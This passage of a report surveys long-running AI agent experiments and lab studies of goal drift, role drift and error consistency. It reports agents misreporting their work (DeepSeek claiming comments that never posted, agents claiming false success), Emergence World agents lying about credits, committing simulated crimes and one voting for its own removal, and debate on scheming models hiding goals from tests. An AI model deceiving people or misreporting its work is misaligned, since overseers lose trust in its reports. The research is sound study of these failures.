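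Other agents checked Opus 5's results, at first by rerunning its code. In late October, four of them reran one proof and found nothing wrong, but rerunning a program only tests whether it gives the same answer. GPT-6 Astra then read the code and saw that the conclusion of one step was stronger than what had been proved. Another reviewer, GPT-6.1 Terra, soon found more mistakes, which Opus 5 often fixed within minutes.

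Correction helped DeepSeek-V3.2 much less. In September, Opus 4.8 discovered that seven comments DeepSeek claimed to have posted on software projects had never appeared, because a tool had failed without warning. DeepSeek cut its self-assessed score from 98.2 to about 30, but in October other agents were still catching it describing their work from memory instead of checking it.

Many agents became idle or repetitive. The harness sent a message to agents that seemed to be doing nothing, but some of them were waiting on purpose, and staff switched the message off in August. That month Binksmith asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal, and many corrected themselves. A pointed question about the plan had also helped Andon Labs' shop agents. In early November, though, most of the Village's agents were posting every few minutes that they were idle. When Tekofsky told Gemini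 3.1 Pro that its tweets had become repetitive and offered it a week off, it agreed, then spent the day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis.

The busiest agents are the hardest to judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash recorded more than 54,000 "jobs" in a ledger, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 built an animal welfare website with 122,729 pages, nearly three for every minute the Village ran. Both returned to the same target every working day for weeks or months. An agent that wants something in Soares's sense would do that, but so would an agent stuck in a loop, and the number of pages doesn't show which it is. The instruction to maximise may also have encouraged the agents to pick something they could count.

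## Simulated towns of agents

Agents in the AI Village use real computers and write to real people. Other experimenters have put agents in simulated towns, where they gather supplies, trade, vote and quarrel, with no task to finish. Altera's Project Sid (2024) ran up to about a thousand agents for a few hours, while Emergence World (2026) ran ten at a time for about two weeks.

### Project Sid in Minecraft

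Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Project Sid*, built their agents for Minecraft, a game about mining materials and making things from them. They wanted to prevent two kinds of failure. An agent on its own can come to believe its own inventions. Asked what it is eating, it might answer "a bagel" when it has no food. The answer goes into its later prompts, and it concludes that it needn't look for any. Even rare errors of this kind add up. If one model call in 1,000 saves a falsehood, an agent has a 63% chance of having saved at least one after 1,000 calls. (The rate is only an illustration.)

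Agents can also mislead each other in designs where one model call produces their speech and another chooses their actions. When Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, the first call may produce "Sure thing!" while the second sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Ahn and colleagues use "coherence" to mean agreement between such outputs at a given moment, which is narrower than keeping to a goal for weeks.

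Their design, PIANO, runs ten modules at once, including ones for memory, setting goals, talking and moving. The modules share a record of the agent's state, and the fast ones don't wait for the slow ones. A controller receives a trimmed version of the record, makes one high-level decision and broadcasts it to the other modules. The talking module then has to speak in line with that decision, so Abby should promise a pickaxe only if she has decided to hand one over. Another module compares an action's expected result with its actual result so the agent can notice failures.

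Twenty-five agents playing separately each collected an average of 17 kinds of item in 30 minutes, and fewer without the comparing module. In a four-hour run, 49 agents together levelled off at about 320 kinds, a third of those in the game. Ahn and colleagues report no count of loops or broken promises, so these results are only indirect evidence that the design reduced either.

The role experiment gave 30 agents the same personality and the same goal of creating an efficient village, in three runs of 20 minutes each. GPT-4o then inferred each agent's job from the smaller goals the agent had set itself. The agents became farmers, miners, guards and so on, and mostly kept to one job. Their actions matched these labels; guards, for example, made fences. Without the module that tracks what others are doing, the agents chose similar jobs and didn't stick to them.

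In the tax experiment, 25 agents had to put 20% of their goods in a shared chest at regular intervals, and on average they did. Three campaigners argued for higher or lower taxes, and the agents voted on changes to the law. In one run, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers froze the law, payments stayed the same despite the campaigning, so the agents were apparently following the law rather than the campaigners. These runs also lasted only 20 minutes, and the agents received a signal each time tax was due. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow a rule when prompted, but not whether they would still do so after two weeks.

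The headline runs of a thousand agents overloaded the game server and left agents unresponsive at times, so the large-scale analysis rests on a single run of 500 agents that lasted two and a half hours. The analysis tracked how Pastafarianism, a joke religion, spread from 20 priests. It counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, so an agent that used either term to complain about the priests would have counted.

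### Five towns with different models

Emergence AI, an American company that builds agent systems for businesses, ran five parallel towns of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four. The company describes the experiment in *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Its technical paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), also gives the prompts and daily counts.

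Each agent had a profession, a diary, a memory of events and a record of its relationships. It could use more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. For example, it could vote only at the town hall. Its energy fell constantly, and it died if its energy reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits, which it earned mainly by presenting its achievements to its neighbours and winning their votes. Agents could also vote to remove one another.

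The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own account, and the other columns from the paper.

| Town | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within about four days | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | 0 |

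The crimes were punches, thefts and arson. The totals partly reflect how long each town lasted, since Grok's agents and Gemini's both committed about 46 crimes a day. The paper gives 237 crimes for the mixed town, compared with the company's count of 352, and does not explain the difference.

Akkil and colleagues also had a model search 70,489 logged actions for lies, then checked its findings against the credit ledger and other records. Claude's town, which had no crimes, had the most verified lies. Typically, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed a credit, while the ledger showed that it had some. One plea to five neighbours counted as five lies, so the 18 lies came from a handful of episodes.

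### Deaths, crimes and drama

News coverage often conflated the deaths with the crimes. Felton wrote in *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World* that Grok went on "an extremely violent crime spree" before its society collapsed. Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, suggests that agents broke the law to stay alive. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, counts the simulated acts as real harm.

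Crime had little to do with whether agents survived. Gemini's town had the most crimes but no deaths, while GPT-5-mini's had only two crimes and all its agents died. Euronews (2026) reports that agents died only by running out of energy or losing a vote, so punches and fires couldn't kill them directly. Theft could contribute to a death by taking the credits an agent needed to recharge.

Emergence AI says GPT-5-mini's agents failed to take the actions needed to survive. Their prompt showed their energy level at every step and included a warning in capital letters that they would die at zero. This looks like a coherence breakdown if the agents were able to take those actions. Recharging was easy enough, but earning credits required organisation, and these agents never voted on any town proposal.

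One case in Grok's town is clearer. An agent named Mira broadcast that its energy was at 0% and that it was dying, and begged for one credit while holding about 15. It never recharged. Akkil and colleagues class this as deception, which it was, but the agent also had the means to stay alive and didn't use them. (The prompt told agents to live and thrive, so begging for energy isn't evidence of a survival drive that nobody asked for.)

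The towns reused the same ten names, and another Mira, this one running on Gemini, formed a couple with an agent named Flora. Both began setting fires. Mira then cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* places the couple in the mixed town. The Romanian report *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual* places them in the Gemini town, which can't be right if all ten agents there survived.

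The company exaggerated when it called this the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself, since the event was a character leaving a simulated town. The harness gave agents personality traits, romantic partners, diaries and a list of core beliefs called a "soul", and required them to report a mood at the end of every turn. A model given such a role will probably write some melodrama, which is little evidence of whether it can keep to a goal. Still, the agent's vote had lasting consequences in the town, whatever produced it.

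Another episode in the mixed town is more relevant to coherence. The agents voted to create a new resident, Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The three surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux, with a welcome protocol and a published letter. Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation about a nonexistent agent, which seems harsh given that the town hall had listed the proposal as implemented. Still, a coherent agent would have noticed after a day or two that Lux had not arrived.

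The same town also produced some sustained work. On day 12, Lovely, an agent running on Claude, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, in which it cited four earlier papers by residents and made four predictions to score later. Lovely also laid 47 bricks in a monument to the dead. Akkil and colleagues did not check the statistics, but the agent had evidently kept track of a project while arsonists were burning down the town.

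### Did the rules wear down with time?

Emergence AI says that over long periods agents begin exploring the boundaries of their environment and sometimes get around its rules. *Eșec total* reports that Satya Nitta, Emergence AI's chief executive, attributes this to the original safety instructions getting lost in background noise during long chains of decisions.

If so, violations should become more frequent as a run goes on. The averages below are a new calculation from the paper's daily totals, which cover 17 calendar dates. They count everything the classifying model flagged, including attempts and lies, before anyone checked the flags.

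| Town | Flags per day, 29 March–5 April | Flags per day, 6–14 April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 | 80 |
| Mixed | 20 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 69, over six dates | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 3, over seven dates | – |

Grok's town doesn't support the claim, because its agents broke the rules from the beginning rather than gradually ceasing to follow them. They were punching each other within hours of the start, and about an hour after the first punch, one agent had stolen another's credits. A test lasting one afternoon would have revealed this behavior.

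Gemini's town fits the claim better, since its rate doubled while all ten agents stayed alive. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the classifier also counted agents' written accounts of their crimes. Claude's town had no flags for nine days, then 29 in the next eight. This is the most suggestive pattern of the five, though 11 of the flags came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

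In the mixed town, flags peaked at 162 on 8 April and had nearly stopped by 13 April. Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have developed some restraint. But Flora and Mira had committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count, and seven of the ten agents died, so flags could have fallen because fewer offenders were left.

Even a clear rise in rule-breaking wouldn't show that the instructions had lost influence. The harness included the prohibitions in the prompt at every turn, so they never dropped out of the context window. Over two weeks, agents also accumulate grudges, run short of credits and see others go unpunished, any of which could lead them to break rules. Researchers could put fresh agents with empty memories into the town as it stood on day 12. If these agents also started burning buildings, the cause would be the state of the town rather than the length of the agents'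 histories. Such factors are easier to control in laboratory tests of goal drift than in a simulated town.

The company also claims that safe agents can learn bad norms from their neighbours, and says that Claude-based agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. In the paper, only one agent, Kade, did this, and only on one day. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home. Those were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. This looks more like retaliation than a change of norms.

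The evidence for influence in the other direction is stronger. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions, compared with about 105 expected at the all-Grok town's rate. But they also filled only three of the ten roles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having different neighbours.

These figures come from one run per town. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" and got the same broad outcomes with different numbers, but doesn't say how many. Fortune (2026) presented the results as showing what kind of world each model builds, but Akkil and colleagues explicitly decline to rank the models.

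The company chose cheaper models over their makers' strongest ones to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks, and it used a version of Grok without reasoning. Akkil and colleagues describe the four models as matched by cost tier, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, above Haiku, while Flash and mini are their makers' budget lines. Claude's town may have been calmer partly because it ran on a bigger model.

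### Did the prompt invite the crimes?

The agents' instructions on crime were mixed. The prompt suggested that agents keep up a need called "influence" by getting proposals accepted, writing blogs, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts such as punching, but it also said that physical violence was criminal. It mentioned theft as an option while calling it illegal and risky. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

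Some roles also encouraged conflict. Anchor's role was to treat complacency as the enemy and to use methods including "physical confrontations". On the first evening in Grok's town, Anchor hit back at another agent and shouted "punch the complacency out!" Anchor had broken a rule, but it was following its role almost word for word, so this is the opposite of goal drift.

The set-up can't explain the differences between towns, because Claude's agents had the same prompt and tools and committed no assaults. But it does affect how to interpret the crimes, because Akkil and colleagues say they supplied the tools to create real moral dilemmas, and an agent that resolves a dilemma badly isn't necessarily incoherent. They also say the rules prohibited deception and hoarding, but the prompts and constitution they print contain no such ban, and elsewhere in the paper they describe lying as breaking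 no explicit rule. Claude's agents did go against one explicit instruction, voting in favour 98% of the time after being told not to vote for everything.

### The case for formal verification

Nitta told Verdict that no amount of guardrails in the model will keep agents predictable over time. He wants a separate safety layer based on formal verification, in which software checks mathematically stated conditions before allowing an action. Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how businesses build agents.

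The argument is partly sound, because a ban in a prompt works only if the model obeys it, while a block built into a tool works whatever the model decides. If the arson tool had been missing, no building would have burned. But the experiment didn't compare towns with and without such checks. The mathematical results that Akkil and colleagues cite concern deliberately hostile prompts and the limits of filtering. They show that training can't guarantee good behaviour, not that agents gradually stop following rules over a long run.

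Checks on actions would also have missed much of what went wrong. Claude's agents lied in ordinary messages, and a system that let them talk could hardly have verified every sentence. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they did too little, which blocking forbidden actions would not have fixed.

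## Laboratory experiments on why agents drift and repeat themselves

Emergence World could not show whether two weeks of history or the state of the town led its agents to break rules. Laboratory experiments can separate such causes because a researcher can rewrite an agent's history, change nothing else and repeat the test dozens of times. But most of the experiments below stop after a hundred exchanges or fewer, and many used models from 2024 and 2025, so applying their results to a shop that runs for months takes some guesswork.

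### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can fail at a long task without drifting. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and its chance falls below 50% at 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it falls below 50% at 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model finishes.

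The formula assumes that the hundredth step is as easy as the first. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and reports the new running total. They ran seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the scoring compared each total with the previous one, so an early mistake didn't make later totals count as wrong.

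This could happen because the text gets longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with fabricated ones and varied the share that were wrong. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size) stayed nearly perfect. But when the history contained errors, all of these models became less accurate, even the largest, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

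An example with invented rates shows how much self-conditioning can matter. Suppose two agents start with a 1% chance of error at each step. The first agent's error rate never changes, while the second's rises by one percentage point after every error it makes. Over 300 steps, the first agent makes three errors on average. The second makes about 19 (1.01³⁰⁰ − 1), and by the end it gets about one step in five wrong. Both agents have the same 5% chance of finishing without an error, because they behave identically until the first one. Self-conditioning therefore affects how well an agent recovers from errors, which *p*ⁿ leaves out because it counts any error as failure of the whole task.

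Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, did much better. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for success instead of continuing the text in front of it, and the harness removes earlier thinking from the history, so the model considers each turn afresh. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results. The Gemma models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors while checking.

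The radio stations were not tested by rewriting their history, but the results of doing so here support the idea that a presenter's old broadcasts can keep a catchphrase going. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They estimate that 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because they include failures where an agent kept repeating a bad action, which a bad plan can also cause.

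The paper's claim that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning is too broad for long-running agents. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, wrote about 1,300 messages in a row in Vending-Bench without calling a tool properly. The running-sum task also gives the model the correct number for every word, and the Qwen3 thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A shop agent can't ignore its past, and even if it reasons well from a false note, it may still make a mistake.

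### When an agent imitates what it did before

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep to a goal or drift from it, which adding numbers doesn't test. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation then pulled it towards a competing goal, such as profit. Each step represented one quarter of trading.

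Their main measure compares two runs. φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into companies matching its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the same share in the test run. Goal drift through action is

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent keeps old investments it should have sold. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. Because they set negative differences to zero before averaging, random variation alone would give an agent a small positive score, though one far below the largest scores they found.

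The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest version, e-mails and news articles criticised the fund's direction for 30 quarters but never directly ordered a change. When the assigned goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models drifted most. When the goal concerned emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a few sentences telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

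This could be either drift or obedience. A fund manager whose clients write to ask for greener investments may reasonably conclude that they have changed their minds. The stronger prompt made clear which instruction took priority, and its large effect suggests that the agents had been weighing the messages rather than losing track of their goal. Arike and colleagues also found that appeals to helpfulness, such as an e-mail about what pensioners needed, swayed the agents more than blunt demands did, a weakness that customers of Claude's office shop had already found.

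In a harder version that tested persistence more directly, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. All the agents had the stronger prompt, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided substantial drift. Its purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few investments it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling the wrong shares than at buying the right ones. In a shop, the equivalent would be an old policy that stays in force because the agent never cancels it, as happened with the café's ban on fresh food.

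Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause by changing the agent's history in three ways:

- They replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents imitate what they appear to have done before.
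- They had GPT-4o mini continue from a history that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual, while Sonnet, for the first time, made purchases that counted as drift.

The second result is closer to o3-mini's failure to call tools than to the adoption of a new goal. An agent that copied random strings could not call its trading tools, and doing nothing gave it the maximum drift score. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Most differences in the third test were not significant either. Still, Arike's and Sinha's teams used very different tasks, and both found that the content of the history mattered more than its length.

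Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect record in the trading simulation is surprising, since in Vending-Bench it declared its business dead and wrote to the FBI. The simulation put agents under pressure and temptation, but it seems to have had nothing like a delivery that arrives later in the day than expected. An agent can resist persuasion to drop its goal and still abandon it after misreading an e-mail. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Sonnet.

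### How conversations move a model out of its role

Neither of these experiments explains why a shop agent would claim to be wearing a blazer. A language model can play many characters, and developers train it to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of that character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction in the model's activations, called the Assistant Axis, and the model's position along it shows how much it is behaving like the default assistant.

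Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, playing an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. When Lu and colleagues pushed further, the models often produced mystical, theatrical text. These outputs resemble Claudius's claim to have a human body and its overnight talk of eternal transcendence, though nobody measured Claude's activations in either episode.

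Lu and colleagues then studied whether ordinary conversations have this effect. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The tested models stayed in role when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply. This suggests that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, although that message is partly a response to what the model has said.

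The findings fit the middle of Claudius's identity confusion better than its beginning. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on itself were among those that pushed it furthest out of role, and Claudius's customers may have prolonged the episode by telling it that a language model can't wear clothes. But practical requests generally kept the models in role, and Claudius first invented its contact at Andon Labs while discussing restocking.

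If the latest message affects a model so strongly, ordinary work should also return it to its normal assistant behaviour. In one example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker in insider trading, and it answered unethical requests. After several turns of practical questions, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. An agent confused about its identity might likewise recover once customers started ordering crisps again.

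Lu and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the drift. If *h* is the model's activation, *v* the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the lowest acceptable position on it, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula moves it up to 5, and if the position is already 6, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to role-play tricks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Most shopkeepers couldn't use it, however, because it requires access to the inside of the model. Lu and colleagues also tested no frontier or reasoning models, and 15 turns of conversation reveal little about an agent that mostly reads stock reports.

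### Two copies of Claude in conversation

When two copies of a model talk only to each other, nobody else is there to correct any drift. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, their conversations tended to drift towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* who read the transcripts says the models usually moved almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude and finally to something like bliss. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kyle Fish of Anthropic, reports that some conversations ended in pages of silence broken only by full stops, and that even hostile openings could lead to the same state.

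Models also reached this state outside open-ended chat. It happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests where models had specific tasks or roles, according to the system card, Anthropic's published report on testing the model. Models with the option to end a conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the mystical material appeared, according to the passage reproduced in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*. The option may have helped simply by keeping the conversations short.

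Scott Alexander offers an explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, comparing the conversations to chains of AI-generated images in which a slight bias grows with each copy. If Claude is slightly warmer or more philosophical than the message it answers, and the other speaker is also Claude, each reply takes the conversation a little further. A tendency that grows by 5% a turn more than quadruples in 30 turns. A human partner would usually interrupt this by asking about something else. (The 5% is only an illustration.)

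Other Claude models end up on different topics, which supports this account. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later Anthropic tests, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and for Opus 4, in about 35%. Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, and Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its words were a performance. So bliss is probably one model family's version of a more general tendency for small habits to grow.

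The overnight exchanges between Claudius and Seymour Cash fit this explanation well, because the two agents shared a model and no customers were awake to change the subject. Feedback between copies can't explain what happens to an agent running alone, although an agent that presents a radio show gets similar feedback when it rereads its old broadcasts.

### Random errors or a wrong goal

These experiments help explain why a breakdown lasts, but not whether another copy of the agent would break down in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, treat this as a question about risk. A model that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a model that fails differently each time is more like a faulty machine. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into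 two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Their "error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error across a set of tasks, from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for perfectly inconsistent ones.

For programming tasks, they scored each automatic test of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then squared the distance from 1. The table shows their formula applied to a single test.

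| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single pass-or-fail test, the share always equals the pass rate. (This follows from the formula; Hägele and colleagues do not report it.) A model that fails every time therefore counts as perfectly coherent, while one that nearly always succeeds gets a high incoherence score. The score measures only the pattern of the remaining errors, not their number.

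The clearest finding is that models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the result, although hard questions tend to take longer. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more inconsistent but about as accurate. This doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because switching between answers may itself make a model write more.

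The effect of model size varied with question difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

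Averaging several attempts reduces variance. In a test with o4-mini, averaging *E* answers cut the variance to about 1/*E* and left the bias unchanged. An agent can't do this after sending an e-mail or selling its stock, because it can't undo the action and try again.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which they expect could dominate as models improve. If they are right, Soares's fourth step is weaker, because an agent that fails in no consistent direction isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

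### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected mainly to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper defines the word narrowly but draws conclusions from its everyday meaning. Under that definition, the post argues, a superhuman system with very little bias and slightly more variance would count as extremely incoherent but could still be dangerous. The post also criticizes the abstract's emphasis as selective, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most experiments. It accepts that the paper has a genuine result about task length.

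One of the paper's authors conceded the point about the word in a comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" as its main term. A second reply apologised for a hastily written blog post about the research but defended the paper. It argued that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of model size did show incoherence rising with intelligence, and that the result on length was extremely robust. (One of those two settings is a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models, which is poor evidence about language models.)

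The most important disagreement is over deception. According to the reply, a scheming model, one that hides a wrong goal, would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. The critic answers that such a model would behave well while being measured. The critic is right that these tests can't detect it, though most behavioural tests have the same limit. David Johnston, another participant, defends a weaker conclusion. A very capable model with a fixed wrong goal should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are slight evidence against such a goal. He calls the paper "extremely weak evidence" that capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

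Other objections concern the measurements. One reader called the result on length trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. That isn't quite true, since a mistake the model makes every time counts as bias. In the table above, variance also has a smaller share when the pass rate is lower. Another reader pointed out that good poker players vary their play on purpose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the results. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding on length but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

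For long-running agents, the larger problem is that comparing separate attempts shows little about consistency within one attempt. Suppose ten copies of a radio presenter each adopt a different political cause and campaign for it for months. Nearly all the deviation across the copies could be variance, even though each copy steadily pursued a goal that nobody had assigned. Something like this may have happened at Claude's station, where Andon Labs thought a different news cycle would have produced a different cause. The first author to reply acknowledged that consistency within a single transcript is a separate property, which the paper did not study. So the paper's results don't rule out the kind of agent Soares worries about, even if nobody could predict which goal it would adopt.

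### Which breakdowns each explanation fits

| Explanation | Breakdowns it fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own errors make further errors likelier | Loops, repeated refusals, catchphrases | The first error, and false notes that a reasoning model trusts |
| The agent imitates its earlier actions | Goal drift, outdated policies, tool calls that stop | Sudden derailment after one misread message |
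| Other people push a competing goal | Discounts and giveaways | Breakdowns with nobody to please |
| Conversation moves the model out of its role | Identity confusion once people challenge the agent, mystical language | Identity claims that begin during ordinary business |
| Two copies amplify a shared tendency | The overnight exchanges in the office shop | Agents working alone |
| Errors vary more between longer attempts | Runs of one model that collapse in different ways | Why one agent keeps to the same mistake for weeks |

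Nothing in the table explains false beliefs well, though they started many of the worst breakdowns. In Vending-Bench, agents misread the delivery date early in the run, when they had few errors of their own to imitate and nobody was pressing them to change course. Self-conditioning can explain why an agent kept repeating that its business was dead, but not why it gave up with hundreds of dollars in the account. These experiments also don't explain invented success, such as the Village agents' reports of work they had not done. Osmani's observation that models grade their own work too generously fits those cases better.

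The table also covers the Pokémon loops only partly. The agent that wrote "cleared Mt. Moon" was acting sensibly on a false note. Sinha and colleagues filled a model's history with wrong answers, but the model always had what it needed to work out the right one. An experiment closer to the Mt. Moon case would put one false statement in an agent's notes, let the agent's surroundings contradict it, and count the contradictions before the agent deletes the note.

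## Long runs that kept to their goal

Software development comes close to that experiment. If an agent's code calls a function that doesn't exist, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reports an error every time it runs until the code changes. The best public evidence that agents can keep to an assigned goal for days or weeks comes from this kind of work. Three projects from the first half of 2026 have detailed accounts, though the person who ran each project wrote the main account of it. The session lengths in the table are estimates made for this report from the published figures.

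| Project | Duration | Agents at once | One session | Human help during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | About a week | About 2,000 | Perhaps 15 to 22 hours | None after the start | Displays real pages slowly, without JavaScript |
| C compiler | Two weeks | 16 | Under three hours on average | A researcher kept improving the tests | Compiles Linux, but its output runs slowly |
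| Bun in Rust | 11 days | About 64 | Probably short | An engineer monitored it on most days | Passed the full test suite, with 19 known regressions |

### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, started with one agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. He asked it to plan a browser, then repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent "lost track of what it was doing", often stopped to claim success when it was nowhere near finished, and got stuck on details. This was a coherence breakdown rather than a lack of ability, since the agent could still write good code in small pieces.

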